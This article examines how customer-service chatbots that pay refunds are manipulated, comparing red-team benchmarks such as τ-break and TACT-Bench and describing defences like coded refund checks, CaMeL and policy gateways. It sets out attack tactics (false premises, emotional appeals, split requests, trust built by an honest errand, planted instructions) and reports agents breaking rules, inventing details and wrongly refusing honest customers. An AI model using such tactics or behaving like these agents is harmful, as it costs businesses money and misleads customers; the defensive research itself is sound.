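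Irarrázaval's assistant also had an easier task than a refund bot. Nobody who emailed it had a legitimate claim to the secrets, so it could refuse every request for them without turning away an honest person. A refund bot has to approve some strangers' requests, so an attacker can get a refund by passing for a customer who is owed one.

### How long is "within minutes"?

None of the large studies reports how long the first break took. Gray Swan awarded prizes for speed in 2025 and used speed to rank the five people who tied for first place, but its published results give the number of breaks and attempts, not how long they took. Jain and colleagues limited the number of rounds and did not record how long the models took to answer.

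The available times come from individual cases, and nobody recorded the people who gave up. The times vary widely. Positive Security's researcher needed two minutes to exploit a familiar web fault in a bank's chat window. Hijackers could take over an Instagram account in minutes once they knew the method. The customer of the small British shop needed about an hour to talk its bot up to an 80 percent discount, and Long spent hours on Claudius.

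The number of attempts gives a rough idea of how long a break takes. If an attacker makes one attempt a minute, an even chance of success at the 2025 rate for direct attacks takes 12 sessions, or about 45 minutes if a direct session had the average number of attempts. At OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra, an even chance takes about 6,900 attempts, or nearly five days of continuous attempts. An expert could need much less time against Astra, and a typical customer much more. A program could send attempts faster, but a company could slow it down by limiting how many messages each customer can send.

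How seriously to take a claim of a quick break also depends on what the person obtained. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic examined a researcher's examples of getting past the safeguards of its model Fable 5. The company concluded that some of the answers did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the distinction is fair, because a bot can say something odd after two minutes without necessarily having disclosed anything it should have withheld.

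"Within minutes" is therefore true if the attacker already has a method that works on the bot, or if the software lacks a basic check, as at Meta, so that the attacker hardly has to manipulate the model. It was at least plausible for a skilled person attacking a typical model of early 2025. It is probably false for an ordinary customer who has to invent a jailbreak for one of the strongest models of late 2026 using only the chat window. Many companies use weaker or older models, though, so it may still be true of some of their bots.

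The time any one customer would need to break a chatbot is little protection, because a company faces all its customers at once. Participants in the 2025 competition caused a violation every 42 seconds on average because so many people were trying. The first customer to find a working method may need days, but if they post it online, everyone else only has to copy it.

All these rates concern attempts to manipulate the model. A customer who falsely says that a kettle never arrived may need only one message to get a refund. Researchers have to test for this kind of lie separately, with bots that must apply a company's rules on refunds and bookings.

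## Customers who lie or argue for refunds: tests built on company rules

Researchers usually build such tests on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Sierra, which builds customer-service agents for companies, launched the benchmark in June 2024, according to the company's *𝜏³-Bench*.

In τ-bench, the model being tested plays a support agent for an invented airline or shop, with a rulebook and tools for looking up and changing database records. A second model plays the customer, following a description of what the customer wants and knows. When the conversation ends, software checks whether the database is in the state that correct handling would have produced. If a customer asks to cancel a ticket that can't be cancelled under the rules, the agent passes by leaving the booking unchanged.

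### From service test to security test

The customers in τ-bench don't scheme to get what they want. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025), Nakash, Kour and colleagues at IBM replaced them with customers who do, and called the new test τ-break.

To find airline tasks where a customer's request would break the rules, the researchers ran all 50 with an agent told to grant every request regardless of the rules. They compared its actions with the correct ones and checked the differences by hand. In 20 tasks, the request led to a real violation, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket or adding insurance after the purchase. For the shop, they added a rule that the agent must verify a customer's identity before any sensitive action, and gave it a tool to do so. This produced another 30 cases. An attack counts as successful only if the agent carries out the specific forbidden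 action, so other mistakes in the conversation don't count.

IBM's automated attacker, CRAFT, consists of four language models. One identifies the rules that block the request. Another devises a false premise under which the request would be allowed, and a third lists true facts that the customer should not mention. The fourth then talks to the agent for up to 30 turns, adapting to its answers. CRAFT could read the agent's entire rulebook, whereas a real customer can read only what the company publishes.

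The best-known results are for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and are now mainly of historical interest. CRAFT succeeded in 70.0 percent of the airline runs. Emotional appeals from a simulated customer worked 50.0 percent of the time, simply asking for the forbidden thing 42.5 percent, and an old, widely copied jailbreak 35.0 percent.

The jailbreak may have done worse than the plain request because a stock jailbreak is easy to recognise, and Nakash and colleagues observed that an agent usually held firm once it had recognised bad intent. But with 80 runs per method, the difference was only six runs and could be chance. CRAFT's lead over the plain request was 22 runs, which is much less likely to be chance. Its success depended on which model played the customer, though. With other models in that role, CRAFT beat the same GPT-4o agent in 42.5 to 66.3 percent of the runs.

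In the shop, CRAFT succeeded in only 2.5 percent of runs against GPT-4o, or 3 out of 120, and simply asking never worked. The two sets of cases test different things, so this does not mean that shops are safer than airlines. The shop's agent had to apply one rule the same way to every customer, and it had a tool for doing so. The airline's rules depended on the type of ticket, the insurance and the reason for cancelling, which gave a dishonest customer much more to lie about. Some models failed even at the shop's simple rule. Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, broke it in 31.7 percent of runs.

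### One try or several

Nakash and colleagues ran every case four times and reported the results as pass@*k*. This is the chance that at least one of *k* runs, picked at random from those they carried out, was a successful attack. If *c* of *n* runs succeeded, then

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Suppose an attack works in two of four runs. There are six ways to pick two of those runs, and only one of the six pairs consists of two failures. Pass@2 is therefore 1 − 1/6, or 83 percent.

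With four runs per case, pass@4 is the share of cases in which the attack worked at least once. For CRAFT against GPT-4o in the airline setting, it was 85 percent, or 17 of the 20 cases. If every case had been equally easy, a 70 percent success rate on one try would have led to 99 percent after four. In the other three cases the attack failed all four times, much as nearly every attempt failed against some targets in the red-teaming competitions. Customers who merely asked got what they wanted at least once in 12 of the 20 cases.

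The benchmark also has a similar-looking measure, pass^*k*, for the chance that *all* of *k* runs succeed. A company can use it to see how reliably its bot serves people, but pass@*k* is more useful if the concern is a customer who closes the window and tries again.

### Reminding the model of the rules

The easiest defence is to change the text the model receives, and Nakash and colleagues tried three versions. In the first, they told the agent that the company's policy outranked everything else and marked the policy with special tags. In the second, they repeated the whole policy before each of the agent's steps. In the third, they repeated only the parts relevant to the customer's request.

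Telling the agent which text took priority over which did little. That fits the later finding by Ye and colleagues that models give little weight to the labels on a text. Repeating the policy helped more, especially when the reminder was short and relevant, but mostly on the first try. Averaged over five models, CRAFT succeeded at least once in four tries in more than 80 percent of the airline cases even with the best of the three defences, compared with 88 percent without any defence.

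A reminder can therefore make a bot less likely to give in during any one conversation, but it does little to stop a customer who is willing to try four times. Even with a reminder, a bot can still accept a lie about whether the rule applies.

### Lies that a lookup would expose

Suppose the airline lets customers with insurance cancel for medical reasons. A customer without insurance says they bought it and have fallen ill. If the agent accepts this claim, it can cancel the ticket while following the rule as written. Unlike someone trying to jailbreak the bot into ignoring its rules, this customer wants the bot to apply them to false information.

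The agent cannot look up whether a customer is ill, but it can check the booking record for insurance, and without insurance the illness makes no difference. It can also look up whether the airline cancelled a flight. Many of CRAFT's successes relied on false claims that the agent could have caught this way. When the researchers removed the model that devised the false premises, CRAFT's success rate against GPT-4o fell from 70.0 to 46.6 percent, not far above the rate for merely asking.

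*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) allows a direct comparison of lies and injections. In its simulated bank, built on τ-bench's successors, dishonest callers attacked four models. Nine scenarios were disputes and reimbursement claims that the customer's own account contradicted. Another nine used injections, which are text written to look like instructions. Together, the four models defended against the injections in 27 of 36 conversations, but against the contradicted claims in only 16 of 36.

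These results are preliminary, because each scenario ran only once and a small model graded the transcripts without checking the database. To pass, an agent also had to recognise what was wrong, so some failures may not have cost the bank anything. Still, the difference is large, and it is in the direction one would expect if developers have trained their models hard against injections and much less against ordinary lying.

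A bot that has tools for checking a customer's claims also has to decide to use them. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports that every model it tested verified what it had been told on its own initiative in fewer than 32 percent of cases, even when it had tools for doing so. Those agents did general tasks, not customer service specifically, but a support bot that trusted people as readily would be easy to cheat.

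Even a chatbot that checks the records may miss important evidence. In *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave eight models refund and fraud cases in the back office of an online shop, with the decisive evidence in order histories, logs or staff notes. Depending on the model, they opened an average of 27 to 51 percent of the pages they needed, and their decisions scored 32 to 55 percent, even with partial credit for reasonable alternatives. GPT-5.1 cited made-up details in 32 percent of its cases.

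Many of those cases looked suspicious at first, but the hidden record cleared the customer. A bot that skips the lookup can therefore wrongly refuse an honest customer as easily as it can pay a dishonest one. Hints about where to look raised the share of necessary pages the models opened by 16 percentage points and their decision scores by 11. A company could get some of this benefit by telling its bot which record settles each type of claim, instead of telling it to watch out for fraud.

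### Broken rules without an attack

Simulated customers who asked for something forbidden, with no strategy for getting it, succeeded 42.5 percent of the time. That rate deserves as much attention as CRAFT's 70 percent, because a bot that gives in to such requests will lose the company money to people who don't realize they have gotten around a rule.

Newer models also break rules unprompted, and the usual scores can miss it. τ-bench grades the final state of the database, so an agent can pass even if it skipped a required check or told the customer something false. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examined 32 airline conversations that GPT-5 had officially passed but that a model acting as judge had flagged for breaking procedure. The judge was right about 30 of them. In some, GPT-5 had offered compensation that the rules did not authorise. In others, it had misstated the cancellation rules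 or what the insurance covered, which is roughly the kind of error that got Air Canada into trouble over its chatbot.

Small models do much worse. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) relabelled conversations from a later version of τ-bench and found at least one rule violation in 123 of 164 conversations by GLM-4.7-Flash and in 151 of 163 by a small Qwen model. Many companies choose small models for support because they are cheap and fast. These violations did not necessarily cost anyone money, but a bot that breaks a rule in three out of four conversations is too unreliable to trust with refunds.

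An honest customer can also be difficult. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a simulated customer who wanted to return a damaged office chair, then chose a replacement instead. The agent, running on GPT-5.4 nano, confirmed the exchange, but in the shop's system it had swapped the chair's entry for an identical one. The customer had not lied, and could not have known from the agent's message that anything was wrong.

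Some of the failures, however, come from flaws in the tests. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found that errors and ambiguities in τ-bench's airline tasks had made the benchmark understate agents' reliability by nearly 50 percent. They also list real and expensive mistakes, including agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. τ-break uses 20 of the original airline tasks, but with new labels and forbidden actions that were checked by hand.

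### Ten service desks and one reply

In December 2025, Zhang published a broader but shallower test, with 100 scripts across ten service settings in which a customer tries to profit from a direct prompt injection. Five models each wrote one reply to every script, and two models graded how far each reply complied with the customer.

Attacks succeeded about 56 percent of the time against airline support and about 28 percent against a hotel front desk. The rate was between 13 and 17 percent for banks, car dealers and shopping hotlines, and under 7 percent for housing, healthcare and second-hand sales. After adjusting for the setting and the grader, Zhang estimated success rates from 6.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.1 to 26.5 percent for DeepSeek v3.2. Newer models were not necessarily safer, since the estimate was 22.5 percent for GPT-5 and 8.5 percent for the older GPT-4o.

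The most effective technique was to split a request into harmless-looking parts and have the model put them together. It worked about 26 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for the least effective technique.

Airlines did badly here, as they did in τ-break, which may be because their rules have so many exceptions. But there were only ten scripts per setting on average, so the ranking could also reflect which scripts Zhang happened to write. The models had no tools, so a "success" means the bot agreed to something without actually issuing a refund. They could also reply only once, so the test doesn't cover attackers who keep arguing, or agents that agree at first and then find a record that contradicts the customer.

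The two graders, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were also among the models tested. There is no obvious favouritism, since both ranked the techniques in the same order and GPT-5 itself did badly. The exact percentages still depend on which replies the graders marked as giving in. Zhang's results are most useful for deciding which of a company's bots to test first, and much less useful for predicting how much a bot will lose.

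### What newer models have changed

Current models handle honest customers far better than GPT-4o did. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* (2026) reports that leading models routinely pass more than 80 percent of the airline, retail and telecom tasks. Sierra therefore added harder banking tasks, in which the agent has to find the rules in 698 internal documents. In March 2026, the best model passed 25.5 percent of these tasks on the first try, and GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4 percent. By the start of December, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3 percent.

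High scores on the older tasks are partly due to cooperative customers. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) introduced new tasks with vaguer, less cooperative customers and misleading records, such as a fully booked flight on the route the customer wants. Gemini 3 Flash passed 82 to 94 percent of the older tasks, depending on the setting, but only 28 to 61 percent of the new ones. In *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026), attacks on 14 models succeeded 26.9 percent of the time when the agent worked alone and 41.1 percent when a simulated user took part. Only some of those attacks concerned refunds, and the two conditions differed in several ways, so the user's presence may not account for the whole increase.

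*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how newer models deal with customers who try to cheat. Six models served as the agent of a simulated shop, and GPT-5.6 Sol played the customer. Unlike the attacker in CRAFT, this one could not read the rules, although each attack aimed at something the rules expressly forbade. In one scenario, the customer wants a refund as a new gift card, sent to an outside email address without the required approval. The customer has a plausible story and a list of tactics to try after each refusal, such as claiming that the request is urgent or that an earlier agent gave permission.

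The researchers compared these prepared stories with attacks that GPT-5.6 Sol improvised. They also tried the stories on agents that had just handled an unrelated, honest request from the same customer. The table shows how often each agent failed.

| Agent | Improvised attack | Prepared story | Story after an honest errand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12% | 28% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 34% | 51% |
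| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22% | 36% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17% | 42% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29% | 47% | 64% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 23% | 48% | 64% |

Some of the failures are wrongful refusals. In some scenarios, the customer gives up and asks for a permitted alternative, such as a refund to a gift card already on the account, and an agent that has become too suspicious to grant it fails. The figures therefore overstate how often the shop would have lost money, but they include wrongful refusals, which a plain attack success rate leaves out.

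The effect of the honest errand is the most worrying result, because it takes an attacker so little effort. Longer conversations alone do not seem to explain it. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Mistral Large 3, conversations with the errand led to failure 57.2 percent of the time, compared with 39.9 percent for equally long conversations without it. Hashemi Rad and colleagues think the errand makes the agent more trusting. If so, customers with a good record could more easily cheat a bot that remembers them, although the same memory helps it recognise someone who has already tried and failed.

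Sending GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash the full policy again just before the attack did not lower their failure rate, which was 51.3 percent with the reminder and 50.4 percent without it. Against the prepared stories, the average failure rate fell from 39 to 30 percent when a second model with the policy, the whole conversation and a checklist reviewed each change before it took effect. But for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, this review slightly worsened a combined measure of refusing attacks and serving honest customers.

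It is hard to say whether the gap between honest and dishonest customers has narrowed since GPT-4o, because the tests differ. The shop in IBM's τ-break was much easier to defend than the one in *TACT-Bench*, which is the only reason GPT-4o's failure rate of 2.5 percent in the first looks better than Claude Opus 4.8's 28 percent in the second. Within *TACT-Bench*, the three leading commercial models resisted the prepared stories better than the three open ones, so there has probably been some progress, though far less than against injections. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted nearly all the direct injections in OpenAI's own tests, yet it failed against 36 percent of the prepared stories. One test counts single injections and the other counts whole conversations, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. *TACT-Bench* did not include GPT-6 Astra, which resists injections even better.

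### Compared with human staff

A company choosing between a bot and human staff needs to know which is fooled more often by customers' lies. Pai and Xian cite American reports of roughly $16 billion to $18 billion in fraud losses for 2025, but those totals cover many kinds of fraud and don't show how often support staff believe dishonest customers. A fair comparison would give human agents the same simulated customers, rulebook and tools as the bot.

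A company also needs to know how many of its customers lie before it can use the share of lies that succeed to estimate its losses. On Klarna's figures, a bot that can make transactions would stop being worthwhile if more than 2.4 percent of its conversations ended in a wrongful $60 refund. If 36 percent of prepared lies succeeded, people telling them would have to account for nearly 7 percent of all conversations to reach that limit. At the 70 percent success rate that CRAFT achieved against GPT-4o, about 3.4 percent would be enough.

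## Putting the rules in code outside the model

A company has much more control over what a manipulated model can do than over how many customers lie or how often their lies work. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed, advises companies to concentrate on safeguards that don't use a language model and that limit what the system can do. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, the job may be unsuitable for a language model.

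In a customer-service bot, this means the model can submit a refund request, but ordinary software approves or rejects it. David C passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A bot that has read a customer's message could then do only what the customer could do without it. The buyer of the missing kettle can file a claim but can't approve it, so the bot shouldn't be able to approve it either.

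### A refund bot that can only ask

Suppose the shop that sold the $60 kettle rebuilds its bot this way. The old refund tool accepted an order number and an amount, and paid. The new one accepts an order number and a reason from a short list, such as "not delivered" or "faulty". It has no field for the customer's name, the amount or the card to credit, so nobody can talk the model into entering the wrong ones. When the model calls the tool, the shop's code does the following:

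1. It takes the customer's identity from the website login. Nothing typed in the chat can change this.
2. It looks up the order and stops if the order belongs to another account.
3. It compares the order with the refund rules. The purchase must be less than 30 days old, and for a "not delivered" claim the courier's record must show that the parcel never arrived. For a "faulty" claim, the warehouse must first have scanned the returned item.
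4. It reads the amount from the payment record, so a refund can never exceed what the customer paid.
5. It checks that the shop hasn't already refunded the order, and marks it as refunded before sending the money. Otherwise a customer with two chats open could collect twice.
6. It sends the money to the card that paid for the order. If the amount is over $100, or the courier's record contradicts the customer, it passes the request to an employee instead.

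If the courier has recorded the parcel as lost, the customer gets the $60 within seconds. If the courier has recorded it as delivered, an employee has to decide, however moving the customer's story in the chat is. The shop could pay small claims like this one without a review, because an employee's time costs money too. A false claim would then succeed, but only once per order and for the price of that order.

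The missing fields also prevent the fault in Tenable's travel agent, whose booking tool could edit the price. Here, even if a customer got the model to output a different price, the code would still read the real one from the payment record.

### What a jailbroken model could still do

Suppose an attacker can have the model make any tool call. The attacker has logged in to their own account, so they can request refunds only for their own recent orders. The code pays the refunds that satisfy the rules. The attacker can't raise the amount of a refund, collect it twice or send it to a different card.

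A dishonest customer could get the same refunds without a jailbreak, by telling the model a believable lie. A jailbreak would only make the request more likely to reach the code. With these checks in place, the shop can worry less about clever prompts and more about false claims that its records can't expose.

An attacker who plants instructions in material the bot reads could do a different kind of harm, because those instructions take effect in an honest customer's chat. A refund would go to that customer's card, so the attacker wouldn't benefit. But the model could show the customer a phishing message, as bunq's assistant did in Blue41's demonstration. If the model also had a tool for sending email, it could send the customer's address and purchase history to the attacker.

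The model could still promise an 80 percent discount, misstate the returns policy or refuse an honest claim, because none of the six steps covers what the bot writes.

### Limiting the loss

The shop can estimate its monthly loss from wrongful refunds as

expected loss = attempts × success rate × cap.

Suppose the shop has 100,000 conversations a month, and in 1,000 of them the customer tries to get a refund they aren't owed. Suppose also that 30% of these attempts succeed, and that the code pays at most $100 without a review. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.30 × $100, or $30,000 a month. This estimate is high because many orders cost less than the cap. Klarna's claims imply a saving of $1.45 per conversation. At that rate, the bot would save the shop up to $145,000 in the same month.

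If the model sets the amount, the formula no longer has a cap. Suppose 299 of the same 300 successful customers take $100 each, but the other persuades the model to pay $50,000, which is how much store credit one of Andon Labs' vending agents agreed to give. The loss is then $79,900, most of it from a single conversation.

A model that is ten times harder to fool would cut the expected loss to about a tenth in either shop. But the shop without a cap could still lose $50,000 in one conversation, and it can't calculate the most it could lose in a month. The shop with the cap would lose $100,000 if all 1,000 attempts succeeded, and it could not lose more than that.

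The number of attempts is the least predictable part of the formula, because a method that works attracts more people. Hijackers used Telegram to share the method that worked on Meta's recovery tool. A limit on each refund doesn't help much if thousands of people claim one, so the shop should also limit the total. If refunds on one day reach twice the usual amount, the code can send all further requests to employees until someone finds out why. Limiting the total also helps with false claims that leave no failed tool calls for anyone to notice.

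### Keeping strangers' text away from the tools

The refund bot reads whatever it is given, and the code checks its requests afterwards. A company can also control which text reaches the model that chooses the actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this, all meant to ensure that untrusted text cannot trigger a harmful action once a model has read it.

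The simplest pattern is the action selector, in which the model translates the customer's message into one of a few predefined actions and never sees the results. A more flexible pattern lets the model write a fixed list of tool calls before it reads any outside data. Instructions hidden in a calendar entry then can't add a call to the list, but they can change the wording of an email the model had already planned to send. In other patterns, a separate model with no tools reads the untrusted documents.

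The paper's customer-service example is a furniture shop whose bot answers questions, files returns, cancels orders and schedules installations. To protect other customers' orders, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend requiring a login or blocking access to other people's data for the whole session. They consider it harder to keep the bot on the subject of furniture. A customer can easily get around a classifier that rejects unrelated messages by putting a question about sofas and an unrelated one in the same message.

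The stricter design compares each message with a list of approved requests and runs one only if the message matches it closely enough. An attacker may still trigger the wrong request, but presumably every request on the list is safe to run. The drawback is that honest customers can't get anything the developers didn't think of. A return is also safe only if the customer is telling the truth, and the example doesn't deal with customers who lie.

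The software can also delete the customer's message once the model has acted on it. In the paper's example, a customer asks for a quote on a car and adds text meant to get a large discount. The model turns the request into a database search, the software removes the message, and the model then presents the offers without the added text in its input. This might well have prevented Chevrolet of Watsonville's chatbot from agreeing to sell a Tahoe for one dollar. But the model also loses everything else the customer wrote, such as why they need a large boot.

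CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is a more elaborate version of these ideas. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, explains how it works. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts the values the plan needs. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks these labels and allows or denies the call.

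Suppose a bank customer asks an assistant built this way to pay last month's rent again. The planning model never reads the descriptions on incoming transfers, so a stranger can't give it instructions by sending two cents with a planted description. The description might still cause the second model to extract the wrong account number. But that number would be labeled as coming from a stranger's text, and the bank's policy could block the payment.

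This protection makes the assistant somewhat less useful. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, report that CaMeL completed 77 percent of its test tasks in its headline configuration, compared with 84 percent for an agent without it. The loss depended heavily on the model, ranging from 3 to 32 percentage points across six model configurations. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the plans are written in a restricted form of Python, which still has features that make it hard to prove in advance where information can go.

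CaMeL suits a personal assistant better than a refund bot because it treats the user's request as trusted, and a shop's customer may be the attacker. It would protect an honest customer from malicious text planted in a payment description, but it would carry out a dishonest customer's plan unless the shop's own policy blocked the refund.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is much easier to apply. Within one session, an agent should do no more than two of the following: process untrustworthy input, have access to sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not act without a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

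A refund bot has all three, and would have only two if it couldn't make transactions. The rule therefore leaves a company with the same choice between a weak bot and an exposed one, except that it allows a bot to have all three if there is reliable validation. The six steps in the kettle shop's code are meant to provide that validation.

In Meta's example of a travel assistant, the assistant asks the user to confirm every reservation or deposit. This works because users have good reason to stop a booking they didn't ask for. But a dishonest customer would confirm their own refund, so a shop needs to approve refunds itself.

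Meta launched its support assistant less than five months after publishing the rule, but the recovery tool used in the Instagram hijackings lacked the email check that could have served as validation.

### From a written policy to code

Companies already have written rules for refunds and cancellations, usually addressed to human staff. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), Hong, She and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined how many such rules code can enforce. They went through the policy in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, sentence by sentence and found 51 requirements for the agent's behaviour. They judged that code could enforce 42 of these, most of them just by checking a tool call before running it, for example by comparing the ticket's owner with the customer trying to cancel it. Across this policy and two other rulebooks, for an in-car assistant and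 a medical-records assistant, the share was 74 percent.

The researchers then wrote the checks and ran 50 airline tasks. When the rules were only in the prompt, GPT-5 broke at least one enforceable rule in 20 percent of the tasks and GPT-4o in 52 percent. With the checks there were no such violations, but that was guaranteed because the code rejected every call that broke one of these rules. The completion rates are more informative, and they didn't fall. GPT-5 completed 70 percent of the tasks with the checks and 68 percent without them, while GPT-4o completed 48 percent with them and 36 percent without. Both differences could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues think the error messages may help, because an agent that learns which rule it broke can try something permitted.

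One of these checks is weak because the model supplies the customer ID that the code compares with the ticket owner's. An attacker who knows the owner's ID and persuades the model to enter it would pass the check. The shop's code should read the ID from the login instead. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised, and that security teams must verify on whose behalf an agent acts.

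Writing dozens of checks by hand takes time, so Yu and colleagues' system, NOMOS, has a language model write the first draft. The model reads a company's policy and expresses each clause as a rule, using a fixed list of conditions. It does this five times, and NOMOS keeps the rules that appear in most of the drafts. Ordinary code then tests the rules for defects. Once the agent is in service, deciding whether to allow an action takes a few microseconds and involves no model. The rules are applied to the company's records and the customer's messages, not to the agent's claims, so an agent can't make a booking by wrongly stating that the customer has agreed to it.

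Yu and colleagues tested NOMOS on τ²-bench with a small open model from Google. It reduced the share of database changes that broke a rule from 66.3 to 2.6 percent for the airline agent, and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent in the shop setting. The airline agent made a third as many changes with NOMOS because the code refused 226 attempts, but it completed somewhat more tasks. Many of the refused changes would have made the task fail anyway.

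The drafts contained errors that a company would need to catch before deployment. One policy told the agent to authenticate customers at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that do the authenticating, so the agent could never have used any of them. Where the policy said to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, the model wrote a rule that forbade payment requests for overdue bills.

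NOMOS caught the first error by comparing the rule with the list of tools. It caught the second by replaying old conversations; the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in the successful ones. In a separate test without the automatic checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could not have worked.

A missing rule is harder to find because nothing goes visibly wrong. Of the 40 violations that remained in the shop, 21 fell under two rules that NOMOS had failed to extract from the policy. One of these rules governed where a refund may be sent. Dishonest customers have a strong reason to evade that rule, and one of the prepared stories in *TACT-Bench* was aimed at a similar one.

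Programming errors are a serious objection to relying on code, as Meta's missing email check showed. But a programmer can test a check in code and rely on the result, whereas a model that rejects a lie ten times may accept it the eleventh time.

Some rules depend on what the agent has read earlier. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, which records which messages and documents may have influenced each action. A company can use it to block any email to an outsider if both untrusted text and confidential data may have influenced it. Such a rule would have stopped Zenity's replica from mailing out customer records, while still letting it write to the consultants. Yu and colleagues report that FORGE raised the share of successful runs from 58 to 98 percent on six selected customer-service tasks. Palumbo and colleagues say it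 offers no guarantee against a harmful action that the policy itself permits.

Companies can now buy this kind of control. In March, Amazon's cloud service, AWS, announced in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) that customers could write rules in plain language and have them converted into Cedar, a language for access rules. A gateway outside the agent's code checks every tool call against these rules. In a sample rule from AWS, only a user with a refund role can use the refund tool, and only for amounts under $200.

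On its own, that rule would be a poor substitute for the kettle shop's six steps, because it would allow ten refunds of $199 for the same order and doesn't compare the amount with what the customer paid. AWS has since added rules that cover a whole session. According to HKU SPACE's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, a repost of an AWS article, such a rule can stop an agent once its total spending reaches a budget, or require a value in one call to match what an earlier call returned. A customer could still get around a session budget by starting a new session, so the once-per-order check belongs in the order database.

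### Rules that need judgement

Hong and colleagues found four kinds of requirement that code can't enforce: the agent's tone, a ban on making things up, some fixed sequences of steps in a conversation, and anything that needs common sense. The airline's agent, for instance, must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and code can't reliably detect whether a customer has asked. The airline could instead use a cruder rule that blocks the compensation tool until the customer types the word "compensation". Code can easily enforce that rule, but it would wrongly block compensation for a customer who writes "I'd like something for my trouble".

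A company can also give the model a small budget for such cases. If the code caps goodwill credit at $10 per customer a year, the model can decide when to grant it and the company knows the most it can lose. Salesforce's scripted steps give the model less discretion. The budget is too small for the customer whose kettle was delivered to a neighbour who denies having it, so an employee still has to decide that case.

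*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a system designed to automate more of the judgement. It uses code to check facts in the company's records and a separate model to answer questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for a change. With JevAct, the share of telecom support tasks that agents solved in all three runs rose for all eight models tested, by an average of 16.9 percentage points. On airline tasks, where the main difficulty is keeping to the booking rules, the share rose for four models and fell for two.

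After JevAct has sent a proposed change back twice, it also lets the next proposal through unchecked, which would be dangerous in a refund bot. This keeps an agent that is working properly from getting stuck, but a jailbroken one could get past the check by repeating its request. A shop would do better to send the third attempt to an employee.

### Customers without a login

The six steps depend on a login, but many shops let people buy without an account. This is less of a problem for refunds if the money can only go back to the card that paid, because a stranger who knows someone's order number can then at most return that person's money to them. The shop can also send a code to the email address stored with the order and ask the customer to type it into the chat.

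Account recovery has no such harmless destination, so a company that offers it still needs people to help owners who can't pass the checks.

### Words that no check covers

None of the checks in this design would have stopped Air Canada's bot, because it never called a tool. Yu and colleagues state that their system does not cover rules about what an agent may say, and Meta says much the same about false information in an agent's replies.

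The shop's software can supply the most sensitive statements instead of the model. After a refund, it can display a fixed confirmation with the amount from the payment system, so the model can't state the wrong amount. It can do the same with prices and discounts. Filters can catch some problems in the rest of the conversation. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) describes filters for prompt injections and sensitive data that work alongside the coded rules, but such filters can miss a carefully worded attack, as bunq's did.

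A company risks misleading its customers with any chatbot, whether or not the bot can pay refunds. That risk is a good reason to write fixed answers to important questions, but a weak reason to withhold a refund tool that has proper checks.

### Employees who approve too readily

Human approval helps only if the reviewer reads the request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and De Ceukelaire found that attackers can sometimes mislead the employee as well as the bot.

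The number of requests sent to employees matters a great deal. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the kettle shop sends them 2 percent of its 100,000 monthly conversations and each takes three minutes to review. That takes 100 hours a month. A more cautious shop that sends 20 percent needs 1,000 hours, or about six full-time employees. If it has only two, they will probably approve requests hastily. Raising the automatic limit from $100 to $150 may be safer, because employees would then have fewer requests and could examine each one properly.

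The reviewer should also see the courier's record, the order and the customer's earlier claims, not just the bot's summary. If the bot has accepted a customer's lie, its summary will include it, as when Claudius passed its customers' stories on to Seymour Cash. The shop can test its reviewers by occasionally sending them a request they should reject.

### Lost flexibility

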